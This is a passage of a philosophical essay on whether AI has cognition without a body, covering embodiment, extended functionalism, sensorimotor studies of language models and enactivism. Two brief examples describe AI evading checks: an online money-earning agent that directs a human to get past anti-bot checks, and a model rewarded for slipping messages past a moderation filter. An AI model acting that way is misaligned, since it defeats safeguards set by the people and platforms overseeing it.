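As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody has such spheres to test, so this part of the argument is speculation. Even if it is right, the spheres would have concepts, just not all of ours. Conceptualization therefore conflicts with humanlike AI cognition but not with AI cognition in general. To rule out AI cognition in general, a critic would also have to claim that a thinker can acquire its first concepts only through a body. Language models make that claim harder to assess because they learn from text written by people, whose bodies have fronts and backs. A model learns from thousands of metaphors about rising spirits without having the physical experience that supposedly comes first.

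### Doing without representations

Replacement draws heavily on robotics. Shakey, a robot that Stanford researchers worked on from 1966 to 1972, photographed the blocks in a room, built a symbolic description of them, worked out a plan and then moved. Some tasks took it days. Rodney Brooks later built robots that worked without such a description. In his robot Allen, sensors connected directly to three mechanisms that competed for control, one each for avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading towards a target. Brooks said that such a robot could "use the world as its own model".

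Other supporters of replacement compare the mind to the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls rises and closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. The governor keeps the speed steady without measuring it, comparing it with a target or calculating a correction.

If all cognition worked like this, what a language model does would not be cognition, because it computes with inner representations. But it's hard to see how all human thought could work this way. Someone who imagines a unicorn can't use the world as a model, because unicorns don't exist. Someone who knows the way from home to the station and to the school can often work out a route between the two without having walked it. Such tasks, which Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call "representation-hungry", include much of what language models do best.

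A weaker version of Replacement, on which people and animals do many things without representations, doesn't conflict with AI cognition. Replacement also doesn't favour living bodies over machines, since Allen and the governor are both machines.

### Causes and constituents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains constitution with the example of a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both cause the scone to rise, but only the baking powder is a constituent of it. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, use the example of a car. Having a motor is part of what it is to be a car, whereas a car with an empty tank is still a car. Everyone agrees that thinking depends on the body at least in the way that the scone depends on the oven or the car on fuel, because a brain without a blood supply soon stops thinking. The dispute is over whether the body is ever a constituent of cognition,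 as baking powder is of the scone.

Many arguments for constitution appeal to coupling. Two things are coupled when the equation for how each one changes contains a term for the other. The height of the governor's balls and the opening of its valve are coupled, and so are the numbers of predators and prey. Clark describes writing in a similar way. A writer often scribbles something before finishing a thought, reads it, and has the next thought because of what is on the page. Defenders of constitution conclude that the brain, the hand and the page form a single cognitive system.

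Adams and Aizawa object that this confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. A bowling ball spins because of how it interacts with the surface of the alley, but the spinning doesn't extend into the alley. Defenders reply that they don't count everything connected to a process as part of it. They exclude the scratching of the pencil, for example, because it is an effect of writing that doesn't feed back into what the writer thinks next. They add that something can be part of a cognitive system without doing any thinking itself, as a single neuron is. This reply answers the objection as stated, but it makes the claim more modest. If the hand belongs to the system only as the alley belongs to a system in which a ball spins, the thinking may still happen in the brain.

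Newen and Gallagher distinguish weak and strong forms of embodiment. In the weak form, a process such as understanding a sentence consists partly of brain activity typical of sensing and moving. In the strong form, it consists partly of something outside the brain, such as posture, movement or the workings of the gut. One of their examples of the strong form is the position of the eyes. A person's two eyes share a field of view of about 135 degrees, and a horse's only 65 to 80, so horses judge depth well over a much smaller area. This shows that anatomy shapes perception, but it doesn't obviously show that the position of the eyes is a constituent of seeing, because something can shape a thing without being part of it, as an oven's temperature shapes a scone.

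Even if the body is a constituent of human thinking, other kinds of cognition may not need one, just as scones rise with baking powder but bread rises with yeast. The claim about the body conflicts with AI cognition only if it holds for every possible kind of cognition, and evidence about people can't show that it does.

### Ada, Adder and Odder

In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark (2008) argues that embodiment theorists have defended two ideas that can conflict. One is body-centrism, the view that the details of a creature's body make a special contribution to its mind, so that a mind like ours needs a body like ours. The other is extended functionalism, the view that the body is one part of a larger system that also includes the brain and the surroundings, and that what matters is how the whole system works, regardless of which part does which job.

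Shapiro's work on vision supports body-centrism. People judge distance partly by moving their heads, which makes nearby objects appear to shift more than distant ones. Shapiro counts these movements as part of seeing and concludes that a creature with a non-human body will have a non-human way of seeing.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë go further and hold that perceiving consists in knowing, without having to think about it, how your movements change what reaches your senses. If you look at the middle of a long horizontal line, its image forms an arc on the curved back of your eye, and the arc changes shape when you look higher. On their account, grasping such changes is part of seeing the line as straight. Noë infers that a creature must have a body like ours to perceive as we do. Clark suspects that O'Regan and Noë have only described how brains like ours happen to get the information used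 in perception.

Extended functionalism draws on experiments such as one in which Ballard and his colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, and tracked their eye movements. Someone who memorised two blocks at a time could have copied the pattern after four looks. People sometimes looked as many as 18 times, according to a passage from the study quoted in Skorburg's *Pragmatism, Embodiment, and Extension*. They seemed to look once for a block's colour and again for its position. When the researchers changed a block's colour while someone was looking elsewhere, the person usually didn't notice. People were using eye movements to fetch each piece of information when they needed it, much as a program fetches numbers from a computer's memory.

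Clark then imagines three accountants. Ada, a human, scans long columns of figures, copies some of them onto a pad, and looks back and forth between the pad and the columns, so she never has to hold many numbers in her head. Adder, a snake-like creature lying on a touch screen, follows the same procedure. Its wriggles make symbols appear elsewhere on the screen, and it reads them by touch, as in Braille. Odder has different senses from both, and does in its head some of the steps that the others do on paper or on the screen.

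An extended functionalist can say that all three have the same thoughts about the accounts. Traditional functionalists don't care exactly where in a brain a step takes place, and extended functionalists also allow it to take place outside the brain.

The accountants expose a gap in the argument for body-centrism. As Clark reconstructs it, Shapiro moves from the first of these statements to the second:

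1. Bodily structures and actions can take part in the processing of information.
2. Creatures can have the same mental states only if they have the same bodily structures and actions.

The fact that a body part takes part in a process doesn't show that the process requires that kind of body part. Ada's hands take part in her accounting and Adder's coils take part in Adder's, but both do the same accounting. Likewise, valves take part in pumping blood, but an artificial heart can pump it with valves of a different design. In a passage that Skorburg quotes, Clark says we can conclude at most that, other things being equal, creatures like us would not have had a certain experience without a certain bodily feature.

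Clark makes an exception for the experience of space. He asks us to imagine creatures that supposedly see the world upside down but climb, reach and plan routes up a mountain without making a mistake or being surprised by their success. It's hard to make sense of the idea that the world really looks upside down to them. Similarly, Rick Grush argues that someone who hears a siren as pulsating must be able to nod or tap along with it in some way. In such cases, being ready to act seems to be part of the experience itself.

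Even here, Clark finds no reason to think that two creatures need similar bodies. A paralysed person, or someone who gets spatial information by an unusual route, can keep the same readiness to act. Newen and Gallagher describe a device that turned the pictures from a head-mounted camera into a pattern of touches on the skin or tongue. After a few hours of practice, a person who had lost their sight could recognise the shapes of a table and chairs. The device worked only if the user controlled the camera's movements, so perceiving this way required action but not working eyes.

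Odder is the most relevant accountant for AI. If we can move steps from the pad into the head without changing the accounting, it's unclear why we couldn't also move them into software. A program with no body would do the same accounting as Ada if it followed her procedure. Studies of how language models add show that many programs don't, so the functionalist again has to say how closely the procedures must match.

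Extended functionalism is therefore a poor basis for the charge that AI has no cognition because it has no body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro complains that functionalist arguments for extending the mind work only to the extent that bodies, as bodies, don't matter. Clark himself ends up defining the body as whatever plays a certain role in the extended system. A critic who denies that AI has cognition because it lacks a body needs body-centrism to be true of all thinkers.

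### Real bodies and imaginary ones

Dempsey and Shani defended a version of body-centrism against Clark in 2013. Their reply, as Skorburg sets it out, focuses on conscious experience. Clark's view implies that a creature with different eyes could have the same visual experience as you if its brain or surroundings made up for the difference. Dempsey and Shani grant that this might happen briefly, by accident or in a carefully designed experiment. But their thesis is about normal creatures that move freely in ordinary conditions, and they think it very unlikely that anything could compensate for a different body across such a creature's whole stream of experience.

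They also argue that the exceptions support them. To make up for what the body contributes, one has to stop it from contributing or turn it into another type of body, which they take to show how privileged its contribution is. But the need for such changes shows only that the body contributes something, not that its contribution is irreplaceable. A cook who replaces butter with oil has to adjust the rest of the recipe, but can still make the cake.

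Skorburg agrees that theories of mind should be judged against real agents in real situations, and he treats this as an objection to Clark's snake example. He also thinks that Dempsey and Shani spend more effort attacking functionalism than supporting their own view, and that they don't address Clark's central point that creatures use their surroundings to save themselves mental work.

Restricting the thesis to normal creatures makes it more plausible but less useful for AI. A language model isn't a normal creature living in ordinary conditions, so we can't infer what it can do from a generalisation about such creatures. The thesis is also about experience, so it leaves open whether Ada and a program could do the same accounting while only Ada felt anything.

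Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, thinks that theorists such as Clark pay too much attention to limbs and eyes and too little to the inside of the body. The brain constantly receives signals about temperature, pain and the state of the organs. In a model by Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar, these signals help shape perception from its earliest stages, rather than adding a feeling once perception is complete. Stapleton suggests that they also give a creature its basic sense that some things matter more than others.

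This may well be true of people. But Stapleton first says that artificial systems will need an internal body if they are to be "cognitive in the way that we are", and then that they will need parts of one to be "genuinely cognitive". Findings about human brains support only the first claim, because the second is about cognition in general. Stapleton also allows that something functionally equivalent to an internal body might be enough, and a machine could perhaps have that.

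### Thinking without senses

Some of the debate about bodies is really about senses. *Grounded Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that researchers often use "embodied" and "grounded" cognition to mean the same thing. But having a body is different from having senses. A person under a deep anaesthetic has a body and senses nothing, while a camera on a wall takes in light with hardly any body. A critic could therefore drop the demand for a body and argue that language models can't think because they have no senses.

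Chalmers (2024) rejects this argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has no mental images and has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. A precursor of the idea is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna was sure this man would know that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

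Chalmers begins by arguing that we can apparently conceive of an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that if something seems conceivable, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason not to. One such reason would be discovering that thinking has a hidden nature involving the senses. Someone could then say that the system is only "schminking", which resembles thinking on the surface, rather than thinking. Chalmers replies that our concept of thinking isn't so closely modelled on humans, and that a system that schminks would in any case be on a par with a person who thinks.

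He finds the same weakness in several other possible reasons for ruling out pure thinkers. Some concepts, such as *red*, plausibly depend on the senses, and some thinking plausibly involves the body. But to rule out pure thinkers, all concepts, including *two*, would have to depend on the senses, or all thinking would have to involve the body. In each case the evidence favours the weaker claim.

The weakest step is probably inferring what is possible from what we can conceive. People who try to imagine a mind doing arithmetic in total isolation may find they have given it an inner voice or a picture of the numerals. Once they take those away, it is less clear what they are imagining. Chalmers himself says his arguments are far from conclusive. Still, they put the burden on the critic to explain what the senses contribute to the thought that seven is prime.

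A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes, truth and itself, and could speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, and probably not *walking* or *dancing*. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it with him. Adding language removes some of these limits. A being that received only text could learn about Obama as people learn about someone from a newspaper, and could use the word "red" correctly while understanding it only in part. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think, but if they do, he would expect them to have roughly these limits, which are fairly narrow.

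Ma and Narayanan also reject the body requirement, taking a body to be a presence in physical space, but unlike Chalmers, they still require grounding. Three of their four conditions for intelligence depend on it. The exception is prediction, because language models predict text well whether or not the text means anything to them. An agent must be able to tell better situations from worse ones to have goals or learn from experience, and it must act and observe the results to learn what causes what. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this.

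Their example is an agent that has to earn a set amount of money online. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares what different jobs pay, and puts more effort into the best ones. A human transfers the money and gets past checks designed to keep bots out, but only on the agent's instructions. A critic could say that the agent has borrowed a body, but a manager who never leaves the office borrows the bodies of the staff in the same sense, and nobody concludes that the staff do the manager's thinking.

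The pure thinker has no contact with any environment, so it would lack this kind of grounding and wouldn't be intelligent by Ma and Narayanan's definition. Both positions could be right, because proving a theorem in isolation is a different achievement from pursuing goals in a changing environment. Ma and Narayanan concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, such as how hard to grip an egg, but they deny that intelligence requires such intuition.

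### What people know without the usual body

Chalmers and Clark argue mostly from imaginary cases, but psychologists have studied real ones. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott explains that the psychologists' results matter for AI because, if humanlike understanding of language depends on having a body, models trained only on text can't understand language as humans do.

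In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people whether sentences such as "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" made sense. People answered by moving a hand towards or away from themselves to press a button. They answered faster when this movement matched the one in the sentence, such as pulling the hand back for "open the drawer". This result became known as the action-sentence compatibility effect, and embodiment theorists often cited it as evidence that understanding a sentence about an action involves preparing to perform it.

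In 2022 Richard Morey and many colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published a preregistered replication of one version of the experiment. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

Other evidence for embodied concepts doesn't depend on that experiment. Reading "kick" activates parts of the brain that help control the leg. In another study, interfering with people's vision while they answered questions made them worse at saying whether a swan has a beak, but not whether it lays eggs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an objection by Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza. Understanding "kick" may simply set off thoughts about moving a leg, and those thoughts may activate the motor areas. The activity would then be a result of understanding the word, not part of it.

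Researchers can test this by stimulating the motor areas with a magnetic pulse, and some have found that this affects how people understand action words. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the motor areas contribute to understanding. But it can't establish that they are constituents of understanding, because interfering with a cause can also change its effect. Turning off an oven stops a scone from rising, for example, but the oven isn't part of the scone. Even if the motor areas were constituents, they are in the brain, so the result would support only the weak form of embodiment.

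Experiments can more easily count against a constitutive claim. If having arms were part of understanding reaching and grasping, people born without arms couldn't understand those actions. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported eight experiments with a small group of people born with missing or severely shortened upper limbs. Results varied somewhat between individuals, but the group recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand movements as well as participants with typical limbs did.

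People born blind provide a similar test for colour. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The gaps in the blind participants' knowledge were mostly particular facts that people seldom mention because everyone can see them.

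An embodiment theorist can fairly reply that all these people had bodies and other senses. Someone without arms can still reach for things with their feet, and someone who can't see a banana can feel its shape. The results count against the idea that a concept requires one particular organ. They don't show whether a person with no body or senses could have concepts, and no experiment on people could test this.

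### What language models know about smells and movements

Many language models learned from text alone, so they offer another way to examine these claims. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. In the human data, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as emotional tone, size and how easy the thing was to picture. Another 3,500 had rated how much they experienced things through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions.

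People don't agree perfectly with one another, so the researchers asked, for each model and each kind of rating, whether the model's ratings were further from a typical person's than another person's would be.

| Subject of the ratings | Comparisons | No sign that the model was further away |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of picturing and similar | 28 | 16 |
| The six senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions with five parts of the body | 20 | 2 |

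The models did worst on the ratings where a body would seem to matter most. Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, gave models the same sensory and motor rating task and also concluded that they have difficulty with it. He suggests training them further on sensorimotor data. If training on written ratings closed the gap, it would show that a model can learn this information without a body.

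All six successes with the senses and actions in Xu and colleagues' study belonged to GPT-4. Its developers had trained it on images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings related to vision. Images can't explain all of the improvement, though, because GPT-4 also came far closer to people's ratings of taste, which are almost unrelated to their ratings of sight. For taste, the gap between the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another fell from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05. Some of the original gap was probably due to a weakness of GPT-3.5 rather than a limit on what a model can learn from text. All four models in the study are now several generations old.

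More recent results are mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts, using experiments in which people list the properties that a word brings to mind. It found a large, consistent gap between people and models in how the listed properties tied the concepts to experience. But it also found signs that two models have internal features for sensory, bodily and social properties. So a model may have information about how a concept relates to the body but not mention it unprompted.

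Qiu (2025) reports that models trained only to predict language develop humanlike conceptual structures, which match people's judgements and some patterns of brain activity. This is compatible with the poor ratings for movement, because two people can organise their concepts similarly and still disagree about how much a flower involves the torso.

Comparing answers with human ratings tests whether concepts are humanlike. A dog would presumably rate a flower much higher for smell than we do, but a low correlation with human ratings wouldn't show that the dog had no concept of a flower.

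Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did worse on actions than on the senses. People may write less about how they move than about what they see and hear, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More detailed descriptions of movement should help the models if the first explanation is right, but not much if the second is. Even the second explanation, though, might mean only that having a body is the best way to find out how a movement feels. The body would then be a source of knowledge and not part of the thinking.

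## The view that only living bodies have cognition

Enactivists think the body has a more basic role in cognition than supplying knowledge about smells and movements. In their view, things matter to a creature only because it has a living body to keep going, and a system to which nothing matters has no cognition, however well it performs. This is the strongest basis for the denial claim, because enactivists identify a condition that people meet and language models seem to fail, and they offer a reason to think that condition is relevant to minds.

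Enactivism covers several theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all enactivists look to living systems to understand minds and treat cognition as embodied activity. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes four varieties, including one that explains perception through action (O'Regan and Noë) and one that does without mental representation (Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin). The classical variety, autopoietic enactivism, bases cognition on the way living things are organised, and it leads most directly to denying that AI processing is cognition.

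### What a bacterium has at stake

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production, to describe what a living cell does. The cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the metabolism needs. A system that produces something other than itself is called *allopoietic*. A car factory is an example, because it makes cars but people have to build and repair the factory. *Human languaging and large language models* (Gahrn-Andersen, 2026) treats human linguistic activity as autopoietic and language models as allopoietic.

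Enactivists also use a more general notion, autonomy, which *We can work it out* defines as a network of processes that actively generates and sustains an identity. The processes can be metabolic, immune, neural or sensorimotor. Engineers call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it works without supervision, but it isn't autonomous in the enactivists' sense because it doesn't make or repair itself.

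Autonomy of this kind is precarious because the network falls apart if it stops working. Unlike a rock, a cell has to stay active to survive. A candle flame is also precarious, since its heat has to keep melting the wax that feeds it, but it can't do anything to avoid running out of wax. Many enactivists therefore also require adaptivity, which an abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople describes as an agent's capacity to monitor and regulate its own course with respect to the limits within which it can survive.

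The usual example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency* that, for enactivists, sugar is good for the bacterium only because its metabolism needs it, and some other chemicals are bad for it because they damage its membrane. The bacterium's own chemistry determines what is good or bad for it, and the bacterium acts on this by swimming towards the sugar. Enactivists call this sense-making, which *Embodiment and sense-making in autism* describes as "the enactive notion of cognition in general".

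### The argument from stakes

These ideas combine into an argument against AI cognition:

1. Cognition is sense-making.
2. A system makes sense of things only if something is at stake for it.
3. Only a body that keeps itself going has anything at stake.
4. AI systems have no such body.
5. AI systems therefore have no cognition.

Pamela Lyon's work on how cognition evolved gives the first premise some support. In 2006 she distinguished two approaches to defining cognition. Researchers can start with human abilities such as reasoning and language and ask which other creatures share them, or start with biology and ask what cognition does for even the simplest organisms. Lyon prefers the second approach. She has since described cognition, roughly, as whatever an organism uses to become familiar with its surroundings, value their features and deal with them productively, so that it can survive,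 grow and reproduce. By that description a bacterium has cognition, because it senses sugar, briefly retains how much there was, and changes its behavior.

This starting point avoids the human bias of many definitions, but all of its examples are alive, so it can't show that only organisms can have cognition.

The second premise distinguishes treating something as good or bad from merely registering it. A thermometer can register a temperature of 40 degrees, but only the patient has reason to worry about the fever. The third premise explains where that worry comes from. Rust on a car is bad only for the driver, whereas starvation is bad for a bacterium whether or not anyone else cares.

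The third premise has to be extended to cover people, because a hunger striker deliberately acts against the needs of her own metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros account for this by giving a person two identities, one as a living body and one as a self-sustaining network of habits. The second identity has its own standards. For example, someone who identifies as a philosopher wants to make a good contribution, and so struggles to get the sentences right. This addition makes the theory more believable, but it also means that metabolism is no longer the only thing that can put something at stake. It is then an open question whether a network of habits could sustain itself in a machine, and the fact that machines have no metabolism doesn't settle it.

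The fourth premise is the least controversial when applied to a language model on its own. The model's parameters are a file that survives when nobody runs it, so in this respect the model is more like the rock than the cell.

### Nothing to lose by talking

In *Large Models of What?*, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply this view to language. They argue that people who praise the linguistic abilities of LLMs rely on two unfounded assumptions, namely that a language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. They see language as something people do, with three features that LLMs lack. It is embodied, it takes place between participants who respond to one another, and it is precarious, because a conversation can go wrong and the speakers can suffer for it.

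Their main illustration is "algospeak", the code words that people use on social media to get past automatic moderation. For example, users who wanted to discuss suicide began to write "unalive" because they feared that the platform would hide posts containing the usual word. They worked out the new word together because they wanted to reach their friends without losing their accounts. A language model can learn the word afterwards, but it has no friends or account of its own.

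Downes, in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, objects that nobody holds the two assumptions Birhane and McGann attack. Even if he is right, their point about stakes doesn't depend on those assumptions. A harder problem is that the example is about why people invent code words, and a system could invent them for another reason. If developers rewarded a model for getting messages past a filter, it might well come up with something like "unalive". The model would then have solved the same problem as the users, even though it had nothing to lose in the way they did.

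Some of the stakes in conversation are social rather than biological. Floridi and colleagues give the example of Alice, who writes that snow is white. Other people can ask her to justify this, and she is responsible for what she said. A model can often produce a justification when asked, but nobody holds it responsible if the justification is bad. This difference is real, but it concerns Alice's standing among other speakers rather than her metabolism. It also leaves open whether the model worked out its justification by reasoning.

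Birhane and McGann conclude that LLMs aren't linguistic agents in the way that people are, and they leave open whether somebody could build artificial ones. This is a weaker claim than that LLMs have no cognition. A critic who wants to use their paper to support the stronger claim has to add that only speakers of the human kind can think, but most animals seem to think without speaking as humans do.

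### Three tests of agency

Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether language models are agents. Their paper first appeared in 2024, and the published version followed in 2025. They start from an idea that they find in many existing definitions, that an agent acts on its own and is guided by goals or standards, and derive three conditions:

- *Individuality*: an agent produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. ChatGPT depends on people for this. It isn't even clear which thing the agent would be, since the candidates include the text that the model processes, the operations it applies and the hardware, which would run any other program just as readily.
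- *Normativity*: an agent's standards come from its own need to keep going. A language model's standards come from the errors and rewards that its developers chose for training.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: an agent is the source of what it does. If the wind pushes you towards a bicycle, you haven't reached for it. A chatbot does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt, but a model that writes its own plan and then follows it meets this condition in part.

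Barandiaran and Almendros compare the basic model with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. The comparison fits a model that retains only text between conversations. But it also helps those who say AI processing is cognition, because nobody doubts that Leonard thinks. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that Leonard is alive and has goals of his own, but then his poor memory is irrelevant.

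Some of their evidence is out of date. They say that ChatGPT never recognises its own mistakes unless someone prompts it. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the code has recognised its mistake without a person prompting it. This doesn't undermine their argument about normativity, because the agent didn't choose working code as its goal. One could reply that children don't choose their first standards either, but get them from evolution and their parents. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an agent can adopt standards from outside. They would say that a child makes those standards its own by fitting them into an identity it has to maintain, and that the model has no such identity.

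They criticise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" because it understates both the dangers and the benefits. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". Its processing is purpose-structured, because it learned from texts that people wrote for purposes, and purpose-bounded, because further training keeps its answers within limits that people can recognise as sensible. But it has no purpose of its own. They therefore say that a machine performs operations and a person performs actions, and use "task" as a neutral word for whatever either can do.

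They also admit that whether LLMs are agents depends on one's theory of thinking. If thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, they say, one can comfortably call LLMs agents. If you read that it will rain and take an umbrella, you have made an inference that a language model can make too, though it would need someone else to act on it. Their conclusion is about agency, so to reach the denial claim one must add that only agents of this demanding kind have cognition, which is close to the first premise of the argument from stakes.

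They leave open whether a system without genuine agency could complete long tasks efficiently. They suspect that AI agents make up for their lack of purposes through brute repetition, using many parallel attempts and long chains of written reasoning. Claude's day and a half of work on the zeta function, with about 60 copies of itself, fits that description. It also largely answers the question. Either a system can pursue a difficult task over many steps without being an agent in their sense, or Claude was such an agent.

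### Bacteria and theorems

On the enactivist view, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has cognition, but an AI system that proves new theorems does not. Enactivists have considered this implication and accept it, though most people who hear it for the first time probably take it as a reason to reject the view.

People who hold this view think impressive results are a poor guide to what cognition is. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that minds arose in nature as living things became better at acting on their own behalf, not from playing chess, and that reasoning came very late. The robot builder Rodney Brooks made a similar point in the title of his 1990 paper, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. An elephant has a rich mental life without proving theorems. If cognition is what bacteria, elephants and mathematicians share, proving theorems can't be its defining feature.

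An enactivist can add that some activities must, by definition, serve the one doing them. A blender breaks up food faster than a stomach does, but it isn't eating, because eating nourishes the eater. On this view, cognition must likewise mean something to the one doing it. A proof written by an AI system means something to the mathematicians who read it but nothing to the system, so the system's processing doesn't count as cognition.

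A blender grinds food but doesn't eat it, because "eating" describes an activity by whom it benefits, while "grinding" describes it by what happens. The enactivist needs "reasoning" to be a word like "eating", but people don't use it that way. They judge whether someone reasoned well by checking whether the conclusion follows and whether the person reached it from the premises or guessed, not by asking what the person stood to gain.

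An enactivist may reply that "cognition" is a word of the first kind even if "reasoning" isn't. But then the first premise settles the matter by definition. If cognition just means sense-making, the claim that AI has no cognition is much weaker than it sounds. It means that nothing is at stake for AI, which many people who think that AI reasons already believe.

The better reply is that the premise is a discovery rather than a choice about how to use a word. Biologists stopped classing whales as fish because they found that whales breathe air and suckle their young, and that grouping them with mammals explained a great deal. Sense-making might explain cognition in the same way. It does so fairly well for simple organisms, since it shows how some actions can be better or worse for a creature without a brain.

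Sense-making explains algebra less well. Kartasheva, in *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, finds that enactivists have stretched the term from biology to sensorimotor, social, linguistic and existential matters without settling how low-level and high-level cognition fit together. *The experiential basis of concepts* tries to fill this gap by arguing that people build even their most abstract concepts from bodily sensations, movements, emotions and dealings with others, and that the concepts would be empty without this basis. If this is right, it explains how human beings get from low-level cognition to algebra. It would count against AI only if there were no other way to get there, and evidence about how people acquire concepts can't establish that.

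### Caring and reasoning

The other main objection is that stakes may explain why a creature cares about anything without explaining how it reasons. Suppose two people check the same proof. One will lose her job if she misses an error, and the other is passing the time on a train. The first will probably check more carefully and keep going longer. But if both follow the same steps and find the same mistake, the stakes don't seem to be part of what makes either of them a reasoner. The enactivist can reply that both have living bodies and that a being with no stakes would never start checking, but that would make stakes a cause of the reasoning rather than a part of it.

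Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, describes organisms much as the enactivists do but draws a conclusion about feeling rather than cognition. An organism has to find energy, repair damage and counter threats, so some states are good for it and others bad. Heylighen takes this to be the origin of feelings such as pleasure, fear and pain, and concludes that AI systems aren't sentient because they don't maintain themselves. Someone could accept this whole argument and still think that AI reasons.

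Even a bacterium doesn't always steer towards what helps it survive. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food and fails to swim towards others that it uses well. Its receptors respond to the shapes of certain molecules, whatever those molecules would do for its metabolism. Evolution tuned the receptors, so their link to survival lies mostly in the history of the species, though some bacteria do steer partly by the state of their own metabolism. A defender of AI could say that training tunes a language model in a similar way. The enactivist can answer that a bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical has still made a mistake by its own standard, because it needed food and didn't get any, whereas a model's false answer is a mistake only by our standard. This is a good answer about what counts as a mistake, but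 it doesn't address how the steering works.

A stronger enactivist reply is that reasoning depends on relevance. Anyone who thinks about a problem has to ignore nearly everything they know. A person planning a picnic considers the weather and not the population of Peru, and doesn't have to go through a list of facts to rule Peru out. If picking out what matters requires a being to whom things matter, then caring is part of reasoning after all. For a long time, AI programs were bad at this kind of common sense, which supported the reply.

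### Froese's change of mind

Tom Froese, who heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), was a sceptic in this debate for years. In 2009 he and Tom Ziemke set out what an AI system would need to meet enactive standards of cognition. According to the PhilPeople abstract of a 2019 essay, he and a co-author doubted that deep neural networks or robots addressed the problem of meaning, and agreed with enactivists that living beings find things meaningful because their own existence is precarious.

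In 2023, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that ChatGPT's fluent output shows how much of human language follows patterns, and doesn't show that the model understands anything. Someone who writes to a bereaved friend mostly uses phrases that thousands of people have used before, often without thinking about each word. Much of the meaning of such phrases lies in how people commonly use them, so a system that models this usage can produce a suitable letter without knowing what grief is. A later version of the paper had the milder title *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*.

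Froese then began to change his position. A 2025 preprint he co-wrote, available on PhilSci Archive, describes indeterminism in LLMs as an unintentional step towards open-ended intelligence. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he reversed his earlier verdict and proposed that LLMs make sense of things. His OIST page offers the paper as one of three entry points to his work.

The paper rests on what Froese calls the AI dilemma. Language models converse fluently without living bodies, so either a system can make sense of things without a living body, or it can talk this well without making sense of anything. Enactivists used to hold that fluent, sensible conversation requires sense-making, and that sense-making requires a living body. These claims caused no trouble while machines couldn't converse. Barandiaran and Almendros describe this period as a cease-fire, in which machines had chess and other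 rule-bound tasks while people had open conversation, jokes and trips to the grocery. In one test of the difference, machines had to work out what "it" referred to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Researchers have since declared that test obsolete because language models pass it.

Froese criticizes the chapter on cognition in *The Blind Spot* (2024), by the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson, a founder of enactivism. They hold that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant. Froese replies that this position owes much of its persuasiveness to AI's past failures, and that LLMs have in practice overcome the problem of common sense.

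Thompson and his co-authors could take the second option and say that LLMs have the competence without the sense-making. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) reports a similar view from the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, that understanding needs neither a body nor inner experience. Froese thinks this option would weaken an enactivist's position. Frank, Thompson and Gleiser's central claim is that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience. If a machine can discuss grief or plan a picnic without lived experience, it becomes harder to say what lived experience contributes when a person does the same.

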